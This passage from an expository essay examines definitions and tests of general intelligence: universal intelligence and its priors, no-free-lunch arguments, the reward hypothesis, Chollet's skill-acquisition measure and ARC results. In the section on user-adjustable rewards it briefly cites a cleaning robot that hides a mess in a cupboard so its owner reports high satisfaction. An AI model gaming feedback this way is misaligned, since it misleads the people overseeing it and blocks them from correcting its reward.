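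An AIXI with the dogmatic prior would obey the dogma even while training on sample environments, unless obeying brought almost no reward. This is a counterexample to Legg and Veness's expectation that very powerful agents such as AIXI would score well on any reference machine if they could first train on such environments.

Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward early, when it has little evidence and relies on its prior, so the prior's biases can last. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, adds exploration. In every computable environment, the average gap between its expected future reward and the best it could then obtain shrinks to zero, whatever the reference machine. But this guarantee compares the agent only with what is possible from its current position, so an agent that has fallen into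 a pit where no action earns reward meets the standard perfectly. BayesExp must also take exploratory actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. And BayesExp does not change the intelligence measure, so the choice of weights would still affect its score.

Traps matter here because they make mistakes permanent. A Bayesian agent like AIXI does approach the best possible performance if the environments are restricted to those where it can always get back from any situation to any other, and if it looks further ahead as time passes. Few people would accept that restriction in a definition of intelligence, since avoiding fatal mistakes is one of the main uses of intelligence.

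### No free lunch

If every possible problem has the same weight, learners cannot be ranked, as the *no-free-lunch theorems* show. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a simple version by counting. Suppose an unknown rule maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. A learner has seen that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict what 0 maps to. Most people would guess 0. But 19¹⁶ rules (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer. If all rules are equally likely, every guess has one chance in 19 of being right, and no method of learning is better than any other.

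Experience alone cannot show a learner which environments are more likely. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with its own fixed rule. Every day brings one number, and only the creatures whose rule gives the right answer survive. After days with 4, 8 and 11, every survivor has those three right. But if every rule was equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 will get a new number right on the fourth day. The same reasoning applies to whole problems, so a learner that has solved a thousand of them knows nothing about the next one unless some series of problems were more likely than others from the start.

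The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to universal intelligence, which weights environments unequally, so some learners score higher than others. But the theorem also implies that these differences in score come entirely from the unequal weights. Simpler environments get more weight, and the results on bad priors show that this rule does little to determine how learners rank when the tester is free to choose the reference machine that defines simplicity.

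Ebtekar and colleagues respond by measuring simplicity relative to an observer instead of absolutely. They favour short programs that can access everything the observer already has, such as installed software, stored files and the internet, which they call the observer's *information vantage point*. For example, "the text of *Hamlet*" is a useful short description only for someone who has the play. If a better programming language is available to the observer, a short program can fetch it, so the original choice of machine matters less. They prove that, up to a constant, another predictor can outperform theirs only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the observer lacked.

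The proof covers prediction, where a wrong guess does not change what comes next. It does not cover agents whose actions can have permanent consequences, and the dogmatic prior depends on such consequences. Using the proposal to measure intelligence would also make scores depend on what the tester knows. That may be the honest position, but it gives up Legg and Hutter's hope for a measure that does not use the human point of view as its standard.

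Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes more generally that a claim that a system is general is undefined, rather than false, unless it specifies a set of tasks, how likely each task is, how performance is scored and what resources the system may use. Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can make a system no longer count as general. This is a serious problem if generality is defined by a pass mark, but less so if it is measured by an average. If scores run from 0 to 1, moving 1% of the weight to other tasks changes the average by at most 0.01, which matters only to a system that was barely passing. The average can fall much further if every task changes slightly, since a system may be reliable on one set of tasks and fail on others that closely resemble them.

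### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. One was Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta. He appeared on The Information Bottleneck podcast's *EP20* (2025), dated December 15. His central claim, quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, was that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general. His example was chess, which people play poorly compared with computers because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory.

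Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that, because of the no free lunch theorem, any finite system must specialize to some extent in the problems it is learning to solve. But he argued that a general system is one whose architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and AI foundation models come close to this. He also found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

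In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that humans are not general in either sense. They argue that even if a brain could in principle compute anything, its finite memory, time and attention limit it to a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. They propose replacing the goal of generality with the speed at which a system learns useful new tasks.

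Hassabis's criterion is too easy to satisfy. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but nobody would call it intelligent before someone installed the software. Being able to represent every function is also different from picking the right one after a few examples, as the number puzzle illustrates. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about neural networks. Well-known proofs show that these networks can approximate any function, but histograms can too, so this ability is not enough for intelligence.

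LeCun's side has the opposite problem. If we count all possible functions equally, humans handle almost none of them, but neither does any other learner, and by the counting argument all learners are equally good. Calling humans "specialized" then doesn't distinguish them from anything else. The chess example is also weaker than it seems, because losing to a computer shows a limit on a person's level of skill, while the dispute was about the range of problems a person can handle. The two sides are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests, because both accept that a finite learner must favour some problems. They disagree about which problems should count when someone uses the word "general".

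Goldfeder and colleagues also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as "not feasible". They argue that an agent spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each one. The objection would be good if the tasks had equal weights, but the weights in the universal measure add up to at most 1, so some finite set of environments contains all but 1% of the total. An agent could ignore every other environment and lose at most 0.01. Leike and Hutter's theorem about stored tables likewise implies that a finite program can come as close to AIXI's score as we like. The table would be far too large to build, so the objection has some practical merit. But the definition can still be useful as a scale even if no agent reaches the top of it.

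### Turning the definition into a test

The earliest attempt to build a test on these ideas, the *C-Test*, predates the definition. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published it in 1998. It uses sequences of symbols generated by programs on a very simple computer with three registers, each holding one symbol. Because the computer is so simple, they could find the complexity of a sequence by brute force, though Legg and Veness report that doing this for a program of 15 symbols meant running more than two trillion programs. The C-Test grades difficulty exactly, which few intelligence tests do. But Legg and Veness consider it incomplete because the sequences do not react to the test-taker, so an agent never has to decide whether to explore.

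In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive test that could in principle assess a machine, an animal or an extraterrestrial. They called it an *anytime* test, a computer science term for a procedure that gives an answer whenever it is stopped, and a better one the longer it runs. They suggested sampling environments at random and setting the scale so that random behaviour scores zero. Legg and Veness adopted both ideas.

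Legg and Veness's test, the *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient* (AIQ), avoids calculating Kolmogorov complexity. A computer generates programs by choosing bits at random, so short programs turn up more often, in about the proportions that the definition requires. The tester runs each program as an environment for the agent and takes a plain average of the rewards. An environment that many programs can produce gets extra weight, whereas in the original formula its weight depends only on its shortest description.

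The test's reference machine is BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, in which nearly any string of symbols is a valid program. An added instruction writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance. Rewards run from −100 to +100, and the first bit of each program determines whether they are reversed. Because some programs never finish, the test discards any program that needs more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. About 90% of programs stay within this limit. The test also replaces the bound on total reward with episodes of fixed length, because there is no practical way to know whether a random program will stay within the bound.

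They tested six kinds of agent, mostly on 10,000 sampled programs each:

- Random chooses actions at random.
- Freq tracks the average reward for each action and ignores its observations.
- Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) are three versions of *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation.
- MC-AIXI is a practical approximation of AIXI that learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

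In episodes of 100,000 steps, the scores rose in the order of this list, as Legg and Veness expected. When they gave MC-AIXI more simulations for planning, its score rose further. In shorter episodes, all the learners scored lower, and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking because its more complex model takes longer to learn.

Legg and Veness also varied the machine by changing the number of symbols on its tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, and by reversing the order of rewards and observations. The results were much the same. This is some evidence that the worst cases in Leike and Hutter's theorems do not arise by accident. But these are small changes to one language, BF. Legg and Veness note that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. They call their experiment a single data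 point, though they find it somewhat reassuring that BF was the first machine they tried. All the agents were either random or general-purpose learners. A harder test would include an agent like the chess specialist, whose rank depends heavily on the weights.

No people took the AIQ test, but in 2011 Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues compared people with a machine on a prototype test with much smaller environments. Each environment had 3, 6 or 9 states with random connections between them, and reward and punishment moved among the states along a fixed random path. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip. According to Legg and Veness, the people did no better than simple Q-learning with a table.

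A measure of intelligence that gives a person and a small table of numbers the same score has failed in about as clear a case as it could face. Legg and Veness attribute this to the environments, whose simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. That is plausible, because a table for nine states has few entries and fills up quickly, whereas a table for anything like a kitchen or a conversation would never fill up. The prototype also did not draw its environments from a universal machine, so the result is more direct evidence against the prototype than against the definition.

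However, the definition also gives most weight to environments with short descriptions, and Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as people. Legg and Veness suggest that a more complex reference machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that each challenge would be as likely in the test as in the real world. People would probably do much better on such a test. But if researchers choose that machine because it ranks people above Q-learning, they are using human performance to set the weights, and the ranking is no longer evidence that the definition is right.

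## Whether one reward signal can stand for every goal

Every environment in the universal intelligence formula expresses a goal as rewards. If some goals cannot be expressed this way, the formula leaves them out, however the tester weights the environments. The *reward hypothesis* claims that every goal can be expressed as rewards. People often confuse it with the claim that an agent which maximizes reward will develop general abilities, or the claim that general intelligence is reward maximization.

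Each claim could be true without the others. A reward for collecting pebbles might produce a broadly capable agent even if no reward could express "be a good friend". Even if every goal had a matching reward, agents might never learn to earn much of that reward. Success at earning reward could be the right definition of intelligence even if engineers built the most intelligent systems by another method, such as training them to imitate people.

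The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This definition is often combined with the claim that every goal is a reward to maximize. It then seems to follow that a machine able to maximize any reward would be intelligent. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) traces the slogan "reward is enough" to this combination.

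### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected value of the cumulative sum of "a received scalar signal", the reward. A scalar signal is a single number at each step, not a list.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals a single reward signal can represent. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Because chance affects what happens, the ranking also covers lotteries, such as an even chance of either of two histories. One policy is better than another if the lottery over histories it produces ranks higher at every step from some point onwards.

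Four of their five conditions come from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. A choice of holidays illustrates them:

- *Completeness* requires a verdict on every pair. You may like Rome and Oslo equally, but you may not find them impossible to compare, as some people find justice and mercy.
- *Transitivity* rules out cycles. If you prefer Rome to Oslo and Oslo to staying at home, you must prefer Rome to staying at home.
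- *Independence* means that adding the same alternative to both sides changes nothing. If you prefer Rome to Oslo, you must prefer a raffle ticket with a 10% chance of Rome to one with a 10% chance of Oslo, as long as the other 90% is the same.
- *Continuity* requires a break-even point. Some chance of Rome, with home as the alternative, must be exactly as good as a certain trip to Oslo. Someone who would not accept even a tiny risk of a plane crash to get Rome instead of Oslo breaks this condition.

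The theorem is that a ranking meets these conditions exactly when we can assign a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that higher-ranked lotteries always have higher expected utility. We get these numbers from the break-even points. If Rome has a utility of 1, home has a utility of 0 and the break-even chance is 70%, then Oslo has a utility of 0.7. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and that rewards get their meaning from the preferences they express.

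These utilities apply to whole histories, but an agent receives rewards one step at a time. The simplest way to convert them is to make each step's reward equal to the change in utility that the step brings. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history, so the four conditions are enough if rewards may depend on everything that has happened so far. But calculating such a reward can require a complete memory of the past. Most work in reinforcement learning uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step, so Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition.

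They call it *temporal γ-indifference*. Suppose that the same step t comes before either of two futures, A and B. The condition says that adding t multiplies the difference in utility between the futures by a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, which does not depend on what A and B are:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

If a week in Rome has a utility of 10, a week in Oslo has a utility of 6, and a day of travel has a γ of 0.9, then putting the travel first shrinks the difference between them from 4 to 3.6. A taste for variety breaks the condition that a first step only multiplies this difference by its γ. Someone might want curry for dinner after a pizza lunch, but pizza after a curry lunch. Their preference reverses with the first step, and multiplying a difference by a number between 0 and 1 cannot reverse its sign.

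To prove that this yields a Markov reward, let B be an empty future with a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t alone. The equation becomes u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A). Applying it to each later step gives a three-step history the utility r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so a goal fits a Markov reward of this kind if and only if it meets all five conditions. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) had reached a similar result for what they call memoryless preferences.

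### Painting two walls

A year earlier, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had found very simple goals that no Markov reward can express. One of them needs only two states and two actions. Suppose a robot paints wall A and then wall B, and can paint each one red or blue. The owner does not care which colour it uses as long as the walls match. The state is just the wall that the robot is facing. (In the original example the agent must choose *different* actions in the two states, which is the same problem with the colour names swapped on one wall.)

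A Markov reward consists of four numbers here, one for each combination of wall and colour. Whatever the numbers are,

(A red + B red) + (A blue + B blue) = (A red + B blue) + (A blue + B red)

The left side adds the totals of the two matching policies, and the right side adds the totals of the two mismatched ones. If both matching policies are optimal, with a total of V each, then the mismatched policies also add up to 2V. Since V is the maximum, each mismatched policy must also total V. All four policies are therefore optimal, and the robot has no reason to make the walls match. Even if the matching policies are allowed to have different totals, they cannot both beat the mismatched ones, because the left side would then be larger than the right.

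*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a Markov reward always makes certain actions optimal in each state, and the agent may choose freely among them. No such reward can make "play rock, paper and scissors equally often" the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be optimal too.

A reward that depends on history can solve the wall problem by giving a reward of 1 if the second wall is the same colour as the first. Legg and Hutter's environments allow this because each reward can depend on the whole history. The problem can also be solved by including the first wall's colour in the state. The difficulty therefore comes as much from how the situation was described as from the limits of reward.

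Still, such goals are not rare when the description is fixed. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets, and they could express fewer as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Random sets may not resemble people's goals, though. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This is a problem for a designer who does not know where an agent will operate, but not for universal intelligence, in which every environment has its own rewards.

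Legg and Hutter exclude some goals by limiting total reward to 1. One example is the goal of a collector who values each additional pebble as much as the last, however many there are. The collector's utility has no upper bound, so no choice of unit can keep it within the limit. Making later pebbles count for less could do so, but it would change how the collector ranks gambles.

### Goals that break the conditions

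Some ordinary goals violate independence. For example, a delivery firm might want to maximize profit while keeping its *expected* emissions to 10 kg a trip or less.

| Option | Expected profit | Expected emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Small truck | $10 | 10 kg |
| Large truck | $30 | 12 kg |
| Electric van | $0 | 0 kg |
| Coin flip: small truck or van | $5 | 5 kg |
| Coin flip: large truck or van | $15 | 6 kg |

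Suppose a firm must keep its average emissions within a limit. It prefers its small truck to its large one, which exceeds the limit. But if a coin flip decides whether to send the truck or an electric van, either truck keeps the average within the limit, and the firm prefers the large one. No reward can reproduce this reversal if the firm maximizes expected total reward. Bowling and colleagues give a similar abstract example and conclude that such objectives do not always fit their notion of a goal. Their conclusion is consistent, but limiting average emissions is a normal purpose, so the example counts against the original claim about "all" goals.

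*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that many biological needs are also minimum requirements. It accepts that having several drives does not by itself rule out a single reward signal, since a formula can combine hunger and thirst into one number, with weights that can depend on the animal's state.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) favours *vector rewards*, which have a separate number for each objective, partly because weighted sums miss some compromises. Suppose three ways of driving a taxi score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety. Any weights that add up to 1 give at least one of the extremes a total of 5 or more, while the compromise always gets 4. A weighted sum will therefore never select the compromise, although most passengers would. A single reward number can still favour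 the compromise if the designer sets it to the lower of the two scores at the end of each trip, which gives 0, 0 and 4.

Strict priorities are harder to express as a single reward. If safety always comes first and speed only breaks ties, no gain in speed can make up for even the smallest extra risk. This preference violates continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a theory for such goals that uses several numbers, compared in order of priority. How many people actually have strict priorities is less clear. Someone who says safety is an absolute priority but drives across town to a better restaurant is accepting a small risk for a small benefit.

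A person may also care about what an agent *would* do in situations that never arise. Abel and colleagues describe a case where two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can favor one over the other, because both produce the same history. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that policies are ranked only by what happens. Abel and Ho, who between them worked on both papers, describe that assumption as one natural choice among others.

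### "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. For example, a squirrel that tries to avoid hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to recall where it buried them, and some social skill to mislead thieves. On this view, nobody has to set a separate objective for each ability. In a footnote, they caution readers not to confuse this claim about abilities with the reward hypothesis.

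Their argument has four premises:

1. In a complex environment, an agent cannot maximize reward without many different abilities.
2. An agent that does maximize reward there must therefore have those abilities.
3. Many different rewards would have this effect, because they call for similar abilities.
4. Agents that learn by trial and error can, in practice, become good enough at earning reward for the abilities to appear.

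If all four are true, a powerful learner in a rich enough environment would become generally intelligent. The argument does not depend on every goal having a matching reward, so the painted walls and the emissions limit do not affect it.

Whether maximizing reward requires many abilities depends on the environment. In the coin-guessing game, the best policy needs only a count of past tosses. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To maximize this reward, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery and set up a company. That is plausible for an agent that can act in the human world, but it would not be true of an agent on a small simulated beach with 50 pebbles.

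This is why critics call the thesis empty. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) describes it as "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and criticizes Silver and colleagues for repeating their claim instead of offering specific evidence. The criticism is fair where the thesis says only that an agent that maximizes a reward has the abilities needed to do so, which is true by definition. Any behaviour maximizes some reward, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge. But they say they mean something stronger, that abilities will emerge from rewards that weren't chosen to produce them. That claim is not empty, and an agent that learned to negotiate when rewarded only for pebbles would support it.

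Silver and colleagues do not say which environments would be rich enough. They reply that the emergence of some form of intelligence does not depend on the details of the environment, since human brains develop sophisticated abilities in every culture. But every human culture contains language, tools and other people, so this comparison cannot show how much an environment can lack and still produce intelligence. Their example of AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind rewarded only for winning, is better evidence. AlphaZero learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go without separate objectives for them, and the same method worked for chess. They accept that these settings are far narrower than the natural world.

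Different rewards may also create very different amounts of pressure to learn. If an agent is rewarded for staying still, perfect performance over a million years might require it to predict earthquakes and negotiate with property developers. But an agent that did nothing might get most of the possible reward, and would have little to gain from learning more. The pressure to learn depends on how much reward each new ability adds, not just on whether the theoretical maximum requires it.

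The premise about learning is the least certain. Silver and colleagues offer it as a conjecture, do not guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and accept that learning will fail in some environments. A pebble collector could settle into walking along one beach every day. Setting up a quarrying company would eventually bring in far more pebbles, but the collector would have fewer at first, and its experience might not suggest that the early loss was worthwhile. Silver and colleagues reply that agents can learn from more than the reward, for example by predicting what they will observe or by watching others.

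Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and some use of language, but they are more doubtful that it could produce an agent that adapts to new goals. Suppose a kitchen robot receives one number that combines tidiness and speed. If its owner stops caring about speed, the robot cannot tell how much of its past reward came from each. A robot that recorded the two separately could change its behaviour almost at once. This is a good argument that separate records help an agent adapt quickly, but it does not show that a scalar reward could never produce an agent that keeps them.

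The biological evidence from Vamplew and colleagues even suggests that a single reward could produce an agent with several internal goals. They describe evolution as optimizing only for reproductive fitness, yet it has produced animals with many separate drives. They accept the possibility, but think that building in several rewards from the start is more practical and safer. On safety, they compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that uses up all the world's resources to make paperclips. This danger is a serious reason not to build such an agent, but it is no reason to doubt that a single reward could produce intelligence, because the agent would be dangerous only if it were highly capable.

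### Rewards that users can change

Silver and Sutton later addressed part of this problem in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI systems trained mainly on human data cannot go far beyond what humans know, and that future agents should learn mostly from their own long-term interaction with the world. They also argue that these agents' rewards should be *grounded*, meaning based on an action's consequences instead of an expert's opinion of it beforehand. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward would come from people who had eaten the cake.

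Silver and Sutton repeat that a single reward may be enough to produce broad capability. But they add that people want a general-purpose AI they can direct towards any goal, which one fixed signal does not seem to provide. They suggest using a neural network to set the reward to suit the user. If someone asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into one number. If the person then reports being unhappy with the results, the network adjusts the combination. The agent still maximizes a scalar at every moment, but user feedback changes how that scalar is calculated.

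The proposal makes it easier to give an agent new goals, but it moves the difficulty to the user's feedback. *Agent-centric learning* gives the example of a cleaning robot that hides a mess in a cupboard instead of removing it. If the owner doesn't look there, they will report high satisfaction, and their feedback won't lead the network to correct the reward. Silver and Sutton expect that people could often fix a bad reward step by step before it did great harm, but they say this isn't guaranteed. Sans's blog post *Entry #3* criticizes them more broadly for speculative language and for dismissing serious technical challenges.

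*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes abandoning reward altogether. It calls the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress on long, structured problems where rewards are rare, such as the video game *Zelda*. Agents would instead plan with predictions of which goals they can reach and which constraints they can satisfy. This is an objection to using reward to build agents. A tester could still score the finished agent by whether it completed the game, and that score would be a reward.

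### Reward maximization as a definition

Legg and Hutter use reward to score agents, not to explain how they became intelligent. They also require success across many environments. Silver and colleagues suggest that general intelligence can be understood as maximizing one reward in one complex environment, where the variety comes from the many subgoals the agent meets. A program like Deep Blue gets a low score on Legg and Hutter's measure because it fails outside chess. On the single-environment view, chess falls short only because it is not rich enough, so the definition is incomplete until someone specifies how rich an environment must be.

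*On the universal definition of intelligence* objects that a reward-based definition overrates greedy agents. In the marshmallow experiment, children could have a treat immediately or wait and get more, and most people would consider waiting more intelligent. But a definition based on total reward also ranks waiting higher, because the child who waits gets more marshmallows. The paper also points out that a child who dislikes marshmallows has no reason to wait. This objection is stronger, because it shows that a reward can measure ability only if the test-taker wants it. The problem is worse for people and animals than for programs whose designers can specify what they maximize.

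Legg and Hutter's definition does not strictly need the reward hypothesis. If reward cannot express some goals, the sum over environments leaves them out, just as it leaves out collecting pebbles without limit. This would distort the ranking of agents only if some agents were good at the omitted goals but bad at similar goals in the sum. For example, an agent that can keep its average emissions under a limit can probably also do well when it is charged a fixed amount per kilogram emitted, which is easy to write as a reward.

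## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new tasks

Legg and Hutter score an agent by the reward it earns, regardless of how it acquired the ability to earn it. Some other definitions also count what a system used to reach its performance, such as practice, built-in knowledge or computing power.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can give a system skill at any task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players who weren't champions found ways within days to beat it reliably. With unlimited training data, even a program that only looks up the most similar past situation in a huge table and copies the action stored there can master a game. Skill is better evidence of intelligence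 in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things in the same way.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. He distinguishes a learner from the *skill program* it produces. During training, the learner encounters situations from a task, gets feedback and revises the program. The finished program then responds to new situations without the learner's help. By this definition, an engineer who writes a chess program is a learner, and the program has skill but no intelligence.

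The formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, but in a different way from universal intelligence. Let S be the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill on the task's test situations. K(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can also read x, so it is small if x already contains most of S. Three quantities are then fractions of K(S):

- *Priors* (P) are the share of S that the learner's initial state supplies: [K(S) − K(S | initial state)] / K(S).
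- *Experience* (E) is the relevant information that is new to the learner, added up over training. Each step adds [K(S | current state) − K(S | current state and new data)] / K(S).
- *Generalization difficulty* (G) is the share of S still missing when we combine the initial state with the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training: K(S | initial state and that program) / K(S).

Chollet uses points on a line to illustrate the difficulty of generalizing. A learner has seen that −0.75 is False and 0.15 is True. The rule "True if above 0" is short and fits both points, but it mislabels −0.1, which is True. A longer program that stores both points and gives each new point the label of the nearer one gets −0.1 right.

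The full formula is

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ v × θ × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the required level of skill, v is the value the tester places on reaching it, and p(C) is the probability of a course of training, C. The sum covers only the courses in which the learner reaches θ, so a learner that often fails gets a lower score.

Suppose S is 1,000 bits long, v is 1, and three systems always reach a skill of 0.9. Two of them start with 200 relevant bits. One learns quickly and absorbs the remaining 800 bits the first time it sees them. The second learns slowly and has to see much of the material again. It receives 1,800 bits in all, because information counts as new until the learner has absorbed it. G is 0.5 for both learners. The third system has S built in.

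| System | Skill | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Slow learner | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| Built-in solution | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test of skill alone would give all three systems the same result.

In the number puzzle 2, 4, 6, 8, the simplest rule that fits the examples also gives the right next number, so G is zero. Multiplying by G therefore means that solving the puzzle adds nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter chose their weights partly to reward this use of Occam's razor. Chollet argues that a task involves no real adaptation if the simplest behaviour that worked in the past still works. But finding the simplest rule can be very hard, and most people would consider doing so intelligent.

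Chollet's measure depends less on the choice of reference machine than universal intelligence does, because it does not use complexity as an exponent. Ten extra bits change a share of a 1,000-bit program by only about one percentage point. However, the measure depends heavily on the tester's choice of tasks and values, which Chollet openly accepts. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to do well at other sports, yet human bodies cannot survive in most of the universe. Human minds are similarly specialized. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. Chollet therefore rejects a universal scale and proposes measuring AI against humans on tasks that matter to humans. This makes testing easier but gives up much of the coverage that Legg and Hutter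 wanted.

### Computing power and other resources

Chollet's formula leaves out computing power, time, energy and risk, though he says others could add them. Goertzel's measure, *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*, includes resources. For each combination of goal, environment and time period, it divides expected reward by a single number that combines the time, memory and energy used. It then adds up the results, weighting each by the importance of its combination.

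An agent that earns a reward of 0.9 with 10 units of resources scores 0.09, while one that earns 0.5 with 2 units scores 0.25. An agent that earns only 0.01 with 0.01 units scores 1, so it ranks highest despite achieving almost nothing. Goertzel also suggests treating reward and each resource as separate objectives, in which case the third agent would no longer outrank the others.

Goertzel measures *intellectual breadth* separately, as the entropy of an agent's efficiency across different contexts. Entropy is higher when the efficiency is spread more evenly. An agent that is equally efficient in eight equally weighted contexts has a breadth of 3 bits, and one that succeeds in only one context has a breadth of 0. Breadth does not measure the level of ability, so an agent that is equally bad in all eight contexts also has a breadth of 3 bits.

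Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, makes scarcity a condition for intelligence, which he defines as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that such a system has limited memory and processing time, works in real time, and is open, which roughly means that it must cope with whatever it encounters. By this definition, AIXI is not intelligent because it has unlimited computing power.

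*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, because people judge animals and human experts partly by what they achieve. This is reasonable because a system could adapt constantly and still do everything badly. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that comparing two systems is more basic than measuring them, and that some pairs may have no ranking.

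Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, starts from Wang's idea of adaptation. One system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes, and some more. Bennett takes this to cover how much data and energy a system needs. He defines an AGI as an *artificial scientist*, a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It can plan and carry out useful experiments, work out causes and effects, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. However, this way of comparing adaptability leaves many pairs of systems unranked. A person can do many things that a pocket calculator can't, but if multiplying two ten-digit numbers in a second is one of the tasks, neither is more adaptable under this definition.

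Legg and Hutter left resources out of their definition for two reasons besides the example of the clever rat. If limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition does not need to mention them. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer that removed those limits, it would be strange to deny that the machines built with it were intelligent. These are good objections to Goertzel's ratio and Wang's condition, but they have little force against Chollet, who does not count computing power.

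Legg and Hutter's measure also favours agents that need little experience, since a slow learner usually misses rewards while it is learning. They disagree with Chollet mainly about prior knowledge. An agent with an enormous stored table can get close to the maximum universal intelligence, but Chollet's formula gives no credit for solutions the agent had from the start.

The better approach depends on what we want to know. A patient wants a surgeon who operates well, however many lessons that took. But someone choosing a trainee for a new kind of operation would want to know how quickly each candidate had learned the old ones. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. This seems right, because a mathematician who learned slowly may still solve problems that nobody else can. Chollet does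 not claim that his definition is the only correct one, and his proposal is most convincing as a rule for designing tests, because any real test is finite and developers can prepare for it.

### ARC-AGI-3

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, because it depends on K. For practical comparisons, Chollet recommends choosing tasks that the systems and their developers have not seen, keeping the systems' prior knowledge similar, and comparing how much experience each system needs to reach the same skill level. His first test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. In each puzzle, the test-taker must infer a rule from about three worked examples and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that people may be born with, such as basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry.

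*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC-AGI. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

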